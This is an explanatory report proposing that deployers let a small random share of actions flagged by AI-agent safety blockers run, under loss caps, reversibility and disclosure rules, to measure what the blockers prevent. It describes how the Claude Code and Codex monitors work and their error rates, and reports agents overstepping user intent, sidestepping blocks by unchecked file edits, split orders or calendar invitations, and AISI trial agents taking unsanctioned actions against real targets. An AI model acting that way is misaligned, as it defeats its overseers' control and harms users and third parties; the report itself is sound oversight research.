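# Letting Some Flagged AI Agent Actions Through for Measurement: Caps, Reversibility, Compensation and Disclosure

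## What a pass-through holdout is and why anyone would run one

A pass-through holdout is a way to measure how much harm a safety check on an AI agent prevents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages and spending money. The organization that runs the agent and is responsible for it (the deployer) usually puts a blocker in front of the riskier actions. A blocker is a classifier, a rule or a reviewing model that can stop an action before it runs, and an action it would stop is called a flagged action. In a pass-through holdout, the deployer lets a small random share of the flagged actions run anyway and records the results.

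A deployer might run a pass-through holdout because blocking an action prevents anyone from seeing what it would have done. One blocked action might have wiped a customer database, while another might have been harmless, making it a false block. Both are logged identically, so the deployer can't use the log to judge what the blocker is worth.

### How an action reaches a blocker

Anthropic and OpenAI have each documented a blocker in detail, for Claude Code and Codex respectively. These coding agents write and run software on a developer's machine. In their manual modes, they ask the developer before taking a risky step, and developers get tired of being asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, which suggests that many approve without reading. So each company built a mode in which a model, instead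 of the developer, decides whether to approve a step.

Claude Code's version is auto mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a page of the product's manual, lists the checks in order, and the first one that applies determines the outcome. The user's own rules come first. Read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder come next, and with a few exceptions these run unchecked. Everything else, chiefly shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network traffic, goes to a classifier, a second language model. The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the files and web pages the agent has read, so hostile instructions hidden in them cannot influence it directly.

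The classifier works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). The first stage returns only a yes or no and leans toward blocking. Any action it blocks goes to the second stage, where the model reasons at length before giving a final verdict. In a typical catch from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

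When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is notified and looks for another way to do the job. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, pause auto mode and bring back the manual prompts. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and retry one by hand.

The counterpart in Codex is Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, a walled-off area where it can read files and edit a set folder but has no network access. To do anything outside the sandbox, it has to file a request. A separate reviewing agent reads the request and a shortened transcript, then approves or denies the request and gives a reason. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer sees the results of earlier actions. According to OpenAI's documentation page, *Auto-review*, a denial comes with an instruction to the main agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround,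 and to continue only by a materially safer path or else stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn. Here too the user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the retry goes back through the reviewer.

### The published error rates

Anthropic's March figures come from three test sets. On 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, the full classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions, while stage one alone would have blocked 8.5%. The full classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The set of 52 is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and a person has to notice and label it. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, so labeling a few cases differently would change the rate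 considerably.

Newer figures came in August 2026. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study that also gave those commands to human testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic hardened the classifier. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points.

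*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, which it labels illustrative. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox. Auto-review checked the other 720 and denied 7. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from March 2026 that users had approved. It also denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping, which OpenAI created because its real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on.

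Outside researchers have measured much higher error rates for auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed 81% of the actions that overstepped. Even among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of those that overstepped and blocked 31.9% of those that didn't. The paper attributes the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload, which seems right, because an error rate depends on the test set as well as the blocker.

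*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) took 97 ordinary tasks from a security benchmark and presented auto mode with actions the tasks did not need, such as a payment to a stranger during a rent update. Auto mode allowed 30% of them, in a weighted count where an irreversible money transfer counts 27 times as much as a needless read. Four rival defenses allowed between 8% and 13%. But auto mode refused only 4 to 8 of 316 actions that the tasks permitted, far fewer than the rivals did. The test cannot show whether auto mode was lax or well judged, because it labeled each action by whether the task needed it, and plenty of unneeded actions harm nobody.

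All these figures share that difficulty. Someone decides in advance which actions count as dangerous, and the researchers compare the blocker's verdict with that label. Even a very good label is a judgment about what an action would do, made without running it.

### Why a count of blocks is not a count of harms prevented

The harm a blocker prevents is the harm that would have occurred without it, minus the harm that still occurs with it. The number of blocked actions doesn't measure either amount.

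The share of blocks that are false depends on how often the agent proposes something dangerous, which Anthropic's March error rates don't include. If 10 of every 10,000 proposed actions are dangerous, a blocker with those error rates stops about 8 dangerous actions (83% of 10) and about 40 harmless ones (0.4% of 9,990), so roughly five in six blocks are false. If 100 of the 10,000 are dangerous, a blocker with the same error rates stops 83 of them and still about 40 harmless ones, so about one in three blocks is false.

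A correct block can also prevent less than it seems to, because the agent carries on afterwards. After the 7 denials in OpenAI's snapshot, the agent took a safer path in 4 cases and asked the user a question in 3. A block only delays an action if the user then approves it, and it prevents nothing if the agent gets the same effect another way. Ji and colleagues found agents doing this by editing files, which auto mode's classifier does not check, instead of running a shell command that it would have checked. Other flagged actions would have failed anyway or been caught by another safeguard.

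Anthropic lists three incidents that auto mode "prevented" inside the company. In one, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Blocking that looks right, but the extra access would have caused a loss only if somebody had misused it, and nobody can now check whether that would have happened. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto have included a denial since mid-May. It calls this "evidence it's doing real work", but a blocker that stopped actions at random would also produce denials.

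Payment companies have faced the same problem for longer. Stripe, which processes card payments for online shops, tells merchants that they cannot know which blocked charges would have been fraudulent.

Two of Anthropic's August results come closer to a real comparison. In one, a model graded coding sessions that a safety pipeline had flagged for review in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Measuring harm in real work is a large advantage over using a benchmark, but users choose their own mode, and those who pick auto mode may do different work. The result also doesn't show what would happen with no check at all, because it compares auto mode only with manual approval.

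The other result comes from Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired. It ran 72 staged prompt injections, which are hostile instructions placed in text that the agent reads, ten times each with and without the blockers. Against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average. With auto mode on, none did. The models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks, so the blocker had very little left to prevent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The reviewer may not account for that whole drop, because leaving full access also restores the sandbox. Comparing results with and without the blocker is the right method, and a pass-through holdout would apply it to the agent's real work instead of staged attacks.

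The denied actions let through for measurement have to be chosen at random, so user retries can't supply the same data. Both products let users retry denied actions, and the results are visible, but people retry the ones they believe to be fine. If nearly all of those turn out harmless, we still learn little about the denials nobody wanted to retry.

### The holdout in five steps

A hypothetical shop uses an agent to issue refunds and place orders with suppliers. The agent takes 1,000,000 actions a month, and the blocker flags 700 of them. That rate, 7 in 10,000, is based on OpenAI's snapshot of its internal coding agents, and a real shop's rate could easily differ. Every other number in the example is invented. In one of the flagged actions, a customer wants to return a pair of shoes, and the agent proposes to refund $40 before the shop has received them.

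1. **Flag.** The blocker gives its final verdict, which is to stop the refund. In a two-stage system like auto mode only the second verdict counts, since anything that stage two clears runs in any case.
2. **Eligibility check.** Software compares the refund with limits that the deployer wrote down beforehand. An eligible action meets every limit and may enter the draw. An excluded action fails at least one and always stays blocked. Of the 700 flagged actions, 280 are eligible and 420 excluded.
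3. **Random draw.** A random number decides whether the eligible action runs. The chance that it does, fixed in advance, is the pass probability. At 5%, an average month lets 14 of the 280 through and leaves 266 blocked.
4. **Execution.** The refund goes out exactly as it would have with no blocker in place. If staff hear about it and chase the customer for the shoes, the result no longer shows what an unblocked refund does.
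5. **Observation.** The shop waits and records what happens. If the shoes come back, this would have been a false block. If they never do, the shop is out $40. Had the block stood, the shop would have paid only once it had the shoes, and nobody would have learned whether this customer would have kept both.

The draw is random among eligible actions, so the 14 differ from the other 266 only by chance, and each represents 20 eligible actions (1 divided by 0.05). If 10 of the 14 prove harmless, the best estimate is 200 false blocks among the 280. With only 14 cases, that estimate could be far off by chance. The draw provides no direct evidence about the 420 excluded actions.

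Stripe has used this method on card payments. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat posted in May 2018, describes a first version that let through a random 5% of the charges Stripe's fraud model would have blocked. In his made-up example, the model would block 100,000 of 1,000,000 charges, and 5,000 of those go through. If 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraud, 80% of the blocks are right, and the model would catch about 80,000 frauds. It misses another 10,000 among the charges it allows, so it catches 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Stripe could not have calculated either percentage without the holdout. The company later replaced the flat 5% with a pass probability that falls as a charge looks more suspicious, to as little as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, so it rarely pays for near-certain fraud.

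Manapat also raised a problem that matters more for agents than for cards. The method requires independent events, but a fraudster whose card fails will try again, so he recommended one draw for the whole payment session. Agents retry too, so a single draw has to cover an action and its retries. If the shop's agent proposes the same refund three times and each attempt gets a fresh 5% draw, the chance that one of them goes through is about 14%, and the weight of 20 is wrong.

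None of the accounts of auto mode and Auto-review cited so far, whether from the companies or from outsiders, describes a test that let randomly chosen flagged actions run to observe the results. A company may be running one privately. For agents, then, the holdout is a proposal. Its precedent comes from card payments, where each event let through is a charge with a known amount and an established dispute process.

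An agent's actions are less uniform, and some, such as deleting a production database, are too harmful to let through even 5% of the time. The proposal therefore admits only actions that meet four limits. First, the action must be small. A severity limit bars certain kinds of harm regardless of the dollar amount, and a dollar cap sets the largest loss that one let-through action may cause. Second, it must be possible to reverse the action, or to offset it with a later one such as a refund (a compensating transaction), before the undo window closes. Third, the deployer must pay for any loss that remains. Fourth, the deployer must tell users about the arrangement. There is also a loss budget, which caps the total loss, and the whole holdout stops when the budget is reached. The $40 refund could meet all four limits, while a $30,000 order that the supplier will not take back fails on size and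 reversal. The 420 excluded actions include such orders and everything else the agent might do that nobody could undo, and these are the actions for which a deployer would most like to know whether the blocker is right.

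## Which flagged actions may be let through: limits on severity and money

The eligibility check applies the severity limit first and uses the dollar cap only for the actions that remain. This is because a shop can't put a dollar amount on some harms, such as sending a customer's home address to a stranger, the way it can on a mistaken refund.

### Harms that a dollar cap can't handle

For almost any deployer, the severity limit should cover four kinds of harm: disclosure of private data, exposure of credentials (passwords and access keys), weakened security, and bodily or legal harm. A shoe shop's agent will rarely cause bodily harm, but a pharmacy's agent could by changing a dose.

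One reason to bar these harms is that nobody can say in advance how large the loss will be. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The upload caused no immediate loss, but someone could later find the token and use it, and the size of the loss would depend on what that person did. A dollar cap alone would count the upload as costing nothing.

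These harms also tend to fall on people other than the deployer. If a refund that was let through goes wrong, the shop bears the loss, but it chose to run the holdout and gets the data. A customer whose address leaks gets nothing from the measurement, and although the shop could pay them afterwards, the address would still be exposed.

Claude Code already has something close to a severity limit. Anthropic calls it a "hard deny", a category of actions that the classifier should never approve. The category includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. In a holdout, such an action would have a pass probability of zero.

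The classifier's ordinary block rules would make a poor severity limit because they group very different losses together. One group includes both sending internal data outside the company and overwriting a code project's history. The shop could never put a price on the leaked data, while the lost history might take a developer an afternoon to fix.

### Grading severity on a scale

Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval used a severity scale from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. A 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all of its source code.

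A deployer could use this scale and let through only flagged actions graded, for example, 3 or lower. It would have to write its own description of a 3, since Anthropic's announcement describes only 0, 7 and 10. It would also have to grade each action before it runs, whereas Anthropic's model graded sessions that had already happened.

A bigger problem is that the examples at the top of the scale describe damage to a company. Leaking one customer's address does the company little damage, so it could get a low grade. The list of barred kinds of action therefore has to be applied first, and the scale used only for the actions that remain.

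*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) defines a more exact severity scale with seven levels, L0 to L6. The level depends on whether the environment offers a way to reverse the action, whether the action reaches another party, and whether it gives anyone new access. A reversible action that affects only the current user is L2, and an irreversible one is L3. An action that reaches another person or shared data is L4, and one that grants new access is L5. L6 is a chain of increasingly harmful actions.

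Software can compute these levels from a table of facts about each tool, so they are easier to check than a model's overall impression. But the scale was designed for attacks, and a shop that barred all actions at L4 or above would block the $40 refund because the money goes to a customer. For a holdout, the more important question is whether an outsider could lose from the action, and this customer gains $40.

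### Six flagged actions

The table applies the severity limit and a $200 cap to six flagged actions by the shop's agents. An action that passes both still has to meet the requirements for reversal, payment and disclosure.

| Flagged action | Severity limit | Largest possible loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 before the shoes come back | Passes | $40 | Eligible |
| Order $150 of shoe boxes | Passes | $150 | Eligible |
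| Order $30,000 of stock | Passes | $30,000 | Excluded: over the cap |
| Send a customer an email that the agent wrote | Fails: could contain another customer's data or a legal promise | Unknown | Excluded |
| Delete a branch on the shared code server | Passes if the branch holds only the shop's own code | Cost of redoing any work that exists nowhere else | Eligible only if software first confirms that another copy exists |
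| Post a script on a public code-sharing site | Fails: could disclose confidential code or keys | Unknown | Excluded |

Most emails to customers are harmless, so instead of excluding them all, the shop could let through a narrower action, such as sending a fixed message to the address on the order saying that the parcel will arrive a day late. The agent then couldn't include anyone else's data.

The text of the command doesn't show whether the branch's work also exists elsewhere. If it does, deleting the branch loses nothing, but losing the only copy of three weeks' work would cost far more than $200. Anthropic had the same problem and now shows its classifier the state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work. The classifier also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private, and an eligibility check needs the same information about projects and uploads.

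The largest possible loss can also be much bigger than the sum the action moves. Suppose the agent's edit to a product page would cut the price of a pair of shoes from $120 to $12. The edit moves no money, but the shop would lose $108 on each sale at the new price. Two sales would exceed the cap, and hundreds could go through before anyone noticed. The edit is eligible only if the shop stops sales at the new price after the first pair.

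### How much the holdout can lose

The shop lets through 14 actions in an average month, each with a $200 cap, so together they can cost at most 14 × $200 = $2,800. If 30% of them do harm, at an average cost of $80 each, the expected loss is 14 × 0.3 × $80 = $336 a month.

The total can exceed $2,800 because the random draw doesn't always pick 14 actions. In about 4% of months it would pick more than 20, and 21 actions at $200 each come to $4,200.

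The draw could also pick the same customer several times. Suppose the blocker flags 20 refunds of $200 each to one customer. If each has a 5% chance of being let through, there is a 26% chance that two or more go out, and the shop could lose $400 or more to one customer who may be dishonest. A per-user cap of $300 would stop the second refund. The cap also limits how much money an honest customer has to wait to get back after a mistake such as a double charge. Once a customer reaches the cap, their later actions count as excluded, and the 14 results no longer represent those actions.

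The loss budget covers all customers together. Suppose the shop sets it at $5,000 a quarter and expects to lose 3 × $336 = $1,008. Ending the holdout only when recorded losses reach $5,000 could exceed the budget, because losses become known late. If customers have a month to send shoes back, the outcomes of about 14 let-through actions are still unknown on a typical day, and those actions could add another $2,800 in losses.

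A safer stopping rule counts every open action as if it will lose the full $200. Before each draw, the shop adds up its recorded losses, $200 for each open action, and $200 for the new one. If the total is over $5,000, the shop stops the draw. With 14 actions open, that happens once recorded losses pass $2,000, roughly double what the shop expects to lose in the whole quarter. As long as no action loses more than its $200 cap, total losses can't exceed $5,000.

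The shop sets aside a flat $200, even for a $40 refund, so that the draw stops for every eligible action at the same moment. If it set aside only $40 for the refund, then as the budget ran low, refunds would still fit but $150 orders would not, and the later results would come mostly from small actions.

The holdout should also stop at once if a let-through action loses more than $200 or causes a barred kind of harm, even if most of the budget is unspent. Either event means the eligibility check is wrong, and the budget was calculated assuming it's right.

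Stopping a holdout because of a run of expensive actions tends to make flagged actions look worse than they are. The shop should fix the stopping rule before the test starts and report whether the rule ended it.

The agent shouldn't keep these accounts itself. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five frontier agents predict how much more budget their tasks would need. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed. Stronger agents were only slightly better at predicting, with a correlation of about 0.35.

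*Token Budgets* (2026), a catalog of 63 cases in which agents overran their computing budgets, warns that a cap on each call doesn't limit the running total, and that misbehaving programs can bypass a cap in the customer's own code. A cap enforced by the service provider is stronger, but it can't add up spending across several providers. A shop that pays through two payment companies would have the same problem, so it needs a single ledger that checks every payment before it reaches either company.

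### Australia's capped tests of financial services

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), a financial regulator, has run live tests under similar caps since 2016. Its "regulatory sandbox" lets companies sell certain new financial services to real customers without the normally required license. The original version lasted 12 months and allowed up to 100 retail clients (ordinary consumers) and 5 million Australian dollars of total exposure, according to Banking Day's *ASIC gets a bigger sandbox*.

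The current version, in force since September 2020, has no limit on the number of clients, as the law firm McCullough Robertson (2020) notes. It instead limits the money involved and the kind of service. The table combines the terms in the Australian Government's *Corporations (FinTech Sandbox Australian Financial Services Licence Exemption) Regulations 2020* (2024) with those in the regulator's guidance, ASIC's *INFO 248 Enhanced regulatory sandbox*. Amounts are in Australian dollars.

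| | Terms of the Australian exemption | Counterpart in a holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of service | Retail clients: only listed products, such as bank deposits and most general insurance. Professional (wholesale) clients: anything except derivatives and loans to buy investments | Severity limit |
| Size of a loan | More than $2,000 and less than $25,000, for up to four years | Dollar cap |
| Each retail client | $10,000 in total across the company's exempt services. Insurance, pensions, bank deposits and bank payment products don't count | Per-user cap |
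| All clients | $5 million in total, including related companies and earlier tests | Loss budget |
| Breach of a limit | The exemption ends automatically | Stopping rule |
| Duration | 24 months, with no extension | Fixed end date |
| Notice | The company tells clients beforehand that it has no license and that some normal protections don't apply | Disclosure |
| Redress | Compensation arrangements, normally insurance of at least $1 million, plus a complaints procedure and membership of an outside disputes body. Insurance and membership continue for 12 months after the test. ASIC can order the company to put right significant harm | Payment by the deployer |
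| Entry | The service must be new or improved, its public benefit must outweigh the harm, and the company's managers must be fit to run it | None |

The total limit restricts the number of clients, much as the old limit on clients did. If every retail client commits the full $10,000, the company reaches the $5 million total at 500 clients. The per-client and total limits both apply to the money clients commit, which a company can add up at once, rather than to what they eventually lose. The shop's stopping rule similarly sets aside $200 for every open action without waiting to see the actual loss.

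The Australian Treasury's *Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) counts 103 applications for these tests since 2020, of which ASIC accepted 19. Most of the rejected applications were incomplete, so the caps don't explain the low acceptance rate. But some companies never applied because they found the limits too tight, and the review criticizes applying the same limits to every kind of business.

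The review's more important finding for a holdout is that ASIC learned little from the tests. Companies did not have to report during a test, and when ASIC asked for progress reports it received none. Of the 16 companies that have left the sandbox, 12 appear to have closed, and there is little information about why. The caps kept the tests small, but ASIC also needed a record of the results to learn from them.

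The Australian Government's *Government response to the Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (September 2026) accepted, without setting a date, the proposal to repeal the current rules so that ASIC can design a more flexible sandbox. Flexible limits would suit an agent holdout too, since $200 is a lot for a refund and very little for a stock order. But someone would have to choose a limit for each kind of action, and a bad choice could do more harm than a crude cap does.

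### Harm spread over several actions

An agent can easily get around a cap on single actions, even by accident, because splitting an order is an ordinary response to a spending limit. Suppose the blocker stops the agent's $30,000 stock order, so the agent places 150 orders of $200 each instead, all within the cap. If each order has a 5% chance of being let through, seven or eight would go through on average, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 2,200.

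The remedy is to add the pieces together. The Australian exemption counts related companies and earlier tests toward the $5 million, and lets only one company in a group test at a time. Anthropic's classifier treats several commands joined in one line as a single action. That works when the pieces arrive together, but to catch 150 orders spread over a week, the shop would have to total everything the agent buys from one supplier or for one purpose.

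Card thieves exploit a different weakness by charging a dollar or two to find out whether a stolen card works, then spending as much as they can. The small charge makes the large loss possible. A shop's agent could do something similar by changing the bank account the shop has on file for a supplier. No money moves that day, so the change seems to cost nothing. But a month later the shop could pay an $18,000 invoice into the wrong account, and the blocker may not flag that payment because paying the supplier is routine.

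*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes how someone can break a harmful goal into steps that each look plausible, so checking steps in isolation isn't enough. *SEAM* (2026) gives an idea of how often agents themselves miss such harms. It tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, using tasks where the hazard appeared only on screen. Its open-weight and flagship agents carried out the harm in 70.9% to 91.6% of those tasks without a reasoning step, and in 17.5% to 51.9% with one. Proprietary models carried out the harm far less often, but they also completed less of the harmless work.

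When *SEAM* added one sentence describing the hazard to the instruction, the rate of harmful actions fell to between 1.1% and 22.0% for all the general-purpose models. The models usually avoided the harm when told about it, but often failed to work it out themselves. A model that decides which actions are eligible could well have the same weakness, although *SEAM* tested agents, not reviewers.

For these reasons the $200 cap has to cover the whole chain, meaning the let-through action, its retries, and any later action it makes possible before the undo window closes. An action is eligible only if its chain can't lose more than $200. The shop could instead let the first step run and halt the chain when losses reach $200. That would protect its money, but the shop would learn only that the chain would have cost at least $200 if left to run, not whether the total would have been $201 or $18,000.

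Applying the limits to whole chains of actions leaves the shop with less data. Suppose that 400 of its 700 flagged actions would meet the limits if judged individually. Of these, 90 are parts of larger purchases that total more than $200, and 30 are cheap steps that could lead to an expensive one. Removing them leaves the 280 eligible actions of the running example. At a 5% pass probability, the shop gets 14 results a month instead of 20. The 120 removed actions are also among those the shop most needs to understand, so the remaining 280 are milder overall.

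### When the eligibility check is wrong

All these limits depend on someone or something correctly judging what an action could do. If a model makes that judgment, its rare mistakes may cause greater total losses than the holdout accepts by design.

Suppose the model wrongly classifies 1% of the shop's 420 excluded actions as eligible. That is 4.2 actions a month. At a 5% pass probability, about 0.21 of them would run each month, or roughly five every two years. If one such action loses $50,000 on average, the expected loss is $10,500 a month, about 31 times the $336 the shop planned for. These numbers are invented, but misclassified actions will add a disproportionate share of the expected loss whenever excluded actions can do far more damage than eligible ones.

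Owiredu-Ashley's experiment gives some evidence on how well models judge severity. Three frontier models graded 188 recorded episodes from a simulated office, where agents read email, kept calendars and shared files. The models' grades matched the rule-based score in 86% to 97% of cases, and their errors tended to be too high. Errors in that direction are reassuring for a holdout, because blocking an action that was graded too high loses data but no money.

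However, all three models graded every L6 chain as L4. The experiment included only a few such chains, and a deployer that bars L4 would have excluded them anyway. The failure matters more when every step in a chain looks mild, because a model that misses the connection between the steps would let the chain into the draw.

The same experiment shows why a severity limit should describe effects rather than tools. In one test, a defense removed the email tool to stop a hijacked agent from sending anything to the attacker. The agent added the attacker's address to a calendar invitation instead, and the benchmark counted the attack as failed. Similarly, if a shop bars only "emails with customer data", an agent could still send that data in a calendar invitation.

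Given these errors, a deployer would do better to admit only a short list of action types, each with its worst case worked out in advance. The Australian exemption treats retail products this way. For purchases, the shop can also give the holdout a payment account that never holds more than $200, so that the bank enforces the cap even when the eligibility check fails. No comparable safeguard exists for private data, so an action should be excluded if there is any doubt about whether it would disclose such data.

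Trials run in July 2026 show what can happen without such limits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents through a simulated hacking exercise 122 times. To measure the models' full abilities, it left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 trials took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

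AISI found no real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. The trials weren't a holdout, since AISI did not mean to let harmful actions reach outsiders. They are still relevant to one, because the agents pursued their task through a channel that AISI had opened for downloading tools. Some agents also found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so a chain of actions can span several agents, and a cap that covers only one session would miss it.

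AISI now plans to limit in advance how far an agent's actions can reach, and to watch trials as they run. It says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. A deployer could make the same mistake with its list of eligible actions, so it should review the list each time it changes the agent's model.

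## Which actions can be undone, and how

To enter the holdout, a flagged action that passes the severity limit and the $200 cap must also be one the shop can undo. Sometimes the shop can restore exactly what was there before, as when the agent rewrites a product description and the shop has kept the old text. Often the shop can only compensate for the action. If the agent charges a customer twice, the shop can refund the second charge, but the customer has still gone without the money for a few days. The refund is called a compensating transaction because it offsets the charge without restoring the exact prior state. If the agent deletes the only copy of the shop's product photos, the shop can neither restore them nor compensate for the loss, so the action is irreversible and stays out of the holdout.

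### The saga pattern

Database researchers worked out how to use compensation in the 1980s. A database normally treats a group of changes as a single transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. A transaction can block other users from the records it needs, so one that runs for hours can cause long delays. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a chain of shorter ones, called a saga, so that other users' transactions can run in between. If the chain stops partway, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for the completed steps.

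The Main Thread's *the saga pattern distributed transactions without 2pc* applies the pattern to an online order. For a $120 pair of shoes, the chain looks like this:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| 1. Create the order | Cancel the order |
| 2. Reserve the shoes | Release the shoes |
| 3. Charge $120 | Refund $120 |
| 4. Book the shipment | Cancel the shipment |

Suppose the first three steps succeed and the carrier then refuses the parcel. The shop's software works backward through the completed steps, refunding the $120, releasing the shoes and canceling the order. This doesn't reverse every effect. The card company may keep a processing fee, and the customer waits several days for the money. Someone else who saw the shoes marked as sold out may have bought a pair from another shop.

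Leftover effects like these are normal. According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, compensation guarantees only that the database ends in a consistent state, which may differ from the state it would have reached if the original transaction had never run. One reason is that compensation does not undo what other transactions did after reading the changed data.

The compensation can also go wrong. arc42's *saga pattern*, a reference page for software designers, lists a charge that times out, gets refunded, and then goes through after all. A refund can also fail, in which case the software tries again and eventually calls in a person. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* therefore recommends writing each compensating step so that repeating it does no damage. For example, an instruction to bring the total refunded on an order to $120 is safe to repeat,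 whereas an instruction to refund $120 pays out $240 if it runs twice.

The order of the steps matters too. The Main Thread's version ends with a confirmation email, which has no compensation. If the shop sent that email first and the charge then failed, it could not take the email back.

A saga starts compensating when a step visibly fails, but an agent can make a mistake even when every step succeeds. For example, a refund to a dishonest customer goes through without an error message, so the shop has to discover the mistake some other way.

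### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions into five classes, R0 to R4, and uses them to label 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. The table lists the classes and the number of tools in each. The last two columns apply the classes to the shoe shop, assuming the action is within the limits on severity and money.

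| Class | What undoing the action takes | Tools | Example from the shop | Place in the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the action changes nothing | 333 | Look up a stock level | Eligible |
| R1, restorable | The deployer puts back the exact prior state | 31 | Edit an unpublished product description after saving the old text | Eligible |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | 18 | Order $150 of boxes that the supplier will take back for a fee | Eligible |
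| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access, passwords and availability belong here | 39 | Give a contractor access to the stock system | Excluded |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or makes up for it | 115 | Send a customer an email | Excluded |

An action can be undone exactly only if someone recorded the prior state in full, the deployer can already restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

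The shop's mistaken price edit, from $120 to $12, shows how an action can meet two of these and fail the third. The shop knows the old price and can type it back in. But once a customer has seen the $12 price or bought at it, changing the price back doesn't return things to how they were. The shop can then only compensate, for example by canceling the sale and giving the customer a voucher.

The $40 refund fails the second requirement because the shop can't withdraw money from a customer's bank account. If the terms of sale let the shop charge the card again when the customer doesn't return the shoes, the refund is R2. If the shop would have to persuade the customer to pay, the refund is R3 and doesn't qualify, however small the sum.

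Researchers disagree about whether a sent email can be remedied. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four similar classes and counts a sent email as compensable, since the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any message meant for outsiders in R4, because the recipient can't unread it. The stricter rule suits most email, but it would bar the shop's fixed notice that a parcel will arrive a day late, even though a second message would fully correct a notice sent by mistake. Whether an action can be recalled is separate from how much harm it does, so a deployer could reasonably count a few fixed messages as compensable if it has checked that a correction fixes the problem.

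### How far the labels can be trusted

Of the 536 tools, 203 change something, and Waghmare and Sufi label 115 of those (57%) irreversible. Only 49 of the 203 are in R1 or R2, the classes where a holdout could let a change through and then undo it. The researchers wrote these draft labels with AI assistance, and the counts don't measure how often agents do irreversible things. The rules are also cautious. A tool gets the class of its broadest effect unless a rule covers the agent's specific use of it, and an unrecognized tool counts as R4.

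To check the labels, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, including every tool in R1 and R2. He gave 148 ratings: 75 matched the registry's labels, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. For all but nine of the ratings, he approved an AI model's proposals in batches. The paper warns that this is one coauthor's assisted review, so the 51% match doesn't estimate accuracy or show that two people would agree.

Sufi disagreed with the registry's labels mostly on the tools a holdout would be most likely to admit. He agreed with 30 of the 34 R4 labels he reviewed, but with only one of the 31 R1 labels. Of the 47 R1 and R2 tools he rated, he moved 26 up to R3 or R4. A deployer that admitted every tool the registry calls restorable or compensable (R1 or R2) would therefore admit more tools that Sufi would exclude than tools he would accept. The disputes were about whether an outsider might see the change, who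 is able to reverse it, and whether to count failures that might happen. A deployer can settle those points for its own systems much better than it could by relying on a general list.

Tool makers can also attach their own hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but these are a poor substitute for reversibility labels. They can't express compensation, so they leave out the R2 class. Waghmare and Sufi could compare hints with labels for 98 of the tools they call irreversible. For 14 of those, the hints implied that the tool changes nothing or that its effects are restorable.

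### Undo commands that went wrong

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undo procedures on test files, code projects and databases. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, and a person then changed a different paragraph. In all four test files, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit brought back the original exactly but erased the person's change. The result would have passed a check that only compared it with the original.

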